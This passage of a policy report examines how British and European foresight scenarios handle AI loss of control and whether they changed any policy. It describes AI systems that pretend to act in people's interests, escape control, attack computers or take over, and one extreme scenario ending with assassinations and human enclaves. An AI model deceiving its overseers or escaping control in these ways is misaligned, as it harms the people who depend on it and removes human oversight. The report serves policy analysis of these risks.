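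In Augmented Growth, developers make AI safe only after dangerous incidents in the real world. Earlier research might have prevented some of those incidents, so the story suggests that safety research was necessary, though a team that read only the score of 5 might conclude otherwise. The office adds that AI may not stay safe, because countries struggle to enforce the standards and dangerous systems could still spread. Many workers also lose skills and depend entirely on AI to do their jobs.

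In Transformation Economy, AI systems generally do what their operators want, and people overrule them less and less. The office expects people will probably become "increasingly disempowered" as they hand over more key decisions, even if the systems remain secure. The security score does not capture this gradual disempowerment because it measures whether individual systems are under control. Tax revenue from wages is also falling while welfare costs rise.

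Slow Burn is the mildest of the three, but its agents sometimes delete emails or fall under the control of hackers. The slowdown could also end suddenly if researchers found a new AI design, and institutions might not be ready.

Even if its scenarios included none with low security, a careful team could recommend manual fallback and rules that reserve some decisions for people. It would have to read the stories closely, because the scores alone would not lead to either recommendation.

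### What it costs to include loss of control

Adding scenarios to a stress test takes little staff time. If eight officials spend two hours on each scenario, Open Frontier and Take-Off together take 32 staff hours. Writing scenarios takes much longer. The Centre for Future Generations worked on its set from August 2024 to April 2025 and consulted 20 outside experts. British departments can avoid most of that work by reusing the government's scenarios.

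A department with very little time could treat loss of control as a shock instead. The office recommends testing plans against three kinds of shock: a policy that fails, a trend that stops, and an event nobody expected. In one of its examples, government checks on AI stop working because nobody can evaluate a general system in all its uses. A team could introduce that shock halfway through Augmented Growth and see which of its policies still worked.

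Acting on a scenario has greater downsides than including it in a foresight exercise. Suppose a regulator tests 50 new models a year, one of which people could not control. The test catches 90% of such models and wrongly fails 5% of the others. On average, it raises 0.9 correct alarms and about 2.5 false ones a year, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false. If each false alarm delays a model by 60 days, the delays total about 150 days a year. In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, some of the delayed models would be helping to develop treatments for patients.

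Giving the models that failed a second, independent test of equal accuracy would cut false alarms to about one every eight years, but it would also reduce the yearly chance of catching the dangerous model from 90% to 81%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage an uncontrolled model would do. A team can study loss of control and still decide that a development limit isn't worth these drawbacks.

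Some scenarios are too extreme to be useful for testing policies. In one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, drones assassinate dozens of political and business leaders within a day in 2032. AI systems with conflicting goals then build a joint successor, and by 2196 the remaining 220 million people live in enclaves it has set aside for them. The Take-Off scenario is easier for a transport ministry to use because in 2030 officials can still ask who could run railway signals without the AI system.

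A vivid disaster can also distract people from other possibilities. When the Government Office for Science discussed its first scenarios with members of the public, participants found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. The exercise was small, but officials may have the same tendency.

A study by the Danish Technological Institute for the European Parliament found value in testing laws against a few carefully chosen events that are unlikely but would have severe effects, though no ready-made method suited EU policy. That advice would allow for one or two scenarios in which control of AI fails, but not a set made up mostly of disasters.

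### Did varying control change the advice in Europe?

The Centre for Future Generations treated control more precisely than the British team. Its nine switches include separate ones for "scalable alignment" and "guardrails against misuse", so its researchers could distinguish an AI system that pursues its own aims from a criminal using a capable one.

However, they used the alignment switch only in some futures. They were less concerned about misalignment if AI did not automate AI research, because such systems would be less capable and less able to act alone. The British team disagreed and included rogue systems in Open Frontier, which has the lowest capability score. The incidents of 2026 support the British choice, at least for limited harm, because models attacked strangers' computers before AI reached that level.

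The centre settled on five main scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Arms Race, Diplomacy and Take-off. It arranged them by the speed of AI progress and by how few developers lead it, and gave each two endings. The endings of Take-off share one story until 2030 and differ mainly in control, though people are no longer really in charge in either. In "The cognitive revolution", AI systems mostly act in people's interests and material wealth grows rapidly. In "Loss of control", many AI systems have only pretended to act in people's interests.

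The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends 20 policy options based on these five scenarios. Its evaluators chose them from more than 40 after rating each for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. The six most urgent are a unified European capital market, AI experts in government, special zones for data centres, AI-powered cyber defence, research into preventing misuse, and basic AI safety science. The full list also includes technology for verifying international agreements. It omits reskilling, income support and a limit on AI development, though one option would prepare tax systems for job losses.

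This advice gives safety more weight than the Forum's no-regret list does, but that may have had little to do with varying whether AI stays controllable. The robustness notes give one verdict for Take-off as a whole, so they don't show whether an option does better when AI systems obey or when they take over. The main reasons for funding safety science are that it would give Europe technical credibility and more influence over global standards, which would apply even if AI stayed controllable. Whether or not control ever fails, verification technology is useful in Diplomacy, where governments negotiate safety rules.

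The selection method also made a limit on AI development less likely to be chosen. The centre preferred options that were politically feasible and useful in every scenario, and left out those highly specific to one. A limit that matters mainly in Take-off would struggle to pass this selection, as it does in the stress test above. The centre's evaluators could check whether the advice depends on AI staying controllable by rating the 40 options again for each ending of Take-off separately.

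### Have such scenarios changed any real policy?

There appears to be no published case in which a loss-of-control scenario changed a law, a budget or a rule. The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to test policies and that demand is steady, but it doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers* carries a progress report from the Centre for Future Generations to its funder. The report describes how the team tracked new AI capabilities, revisited its assumptions and revised the scenarios, but it gives no evidence of any effect on policy.

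The scenarios may still have had effects that weren't made public, since officials hold these workshops in private and a minister who drops a bad idea early rarely announces it. The British Budget of October 2026 funded a unit to deal with AI systems operating outside their intended controls, four months after the government published Take-Off. But AI models had attacked real computers that summer, including during the government's own tests, which is a more likely reason for the unit than Take-Off.

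The most detailed example of use comes from Britain's health department, which kept three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about them. It also redefined security as whether governance can manage risk "without constraining competitiveness". Take-Off still includes a system that escapes control, but a hospital manager working from the new definition might talk only about the burden of regulation. The published account describes how the department adapted the scenarios, but not which health policies changed as a result. A department could fill that gap by publishing its stress-test table with the versions of the policy from before and after the workshop.
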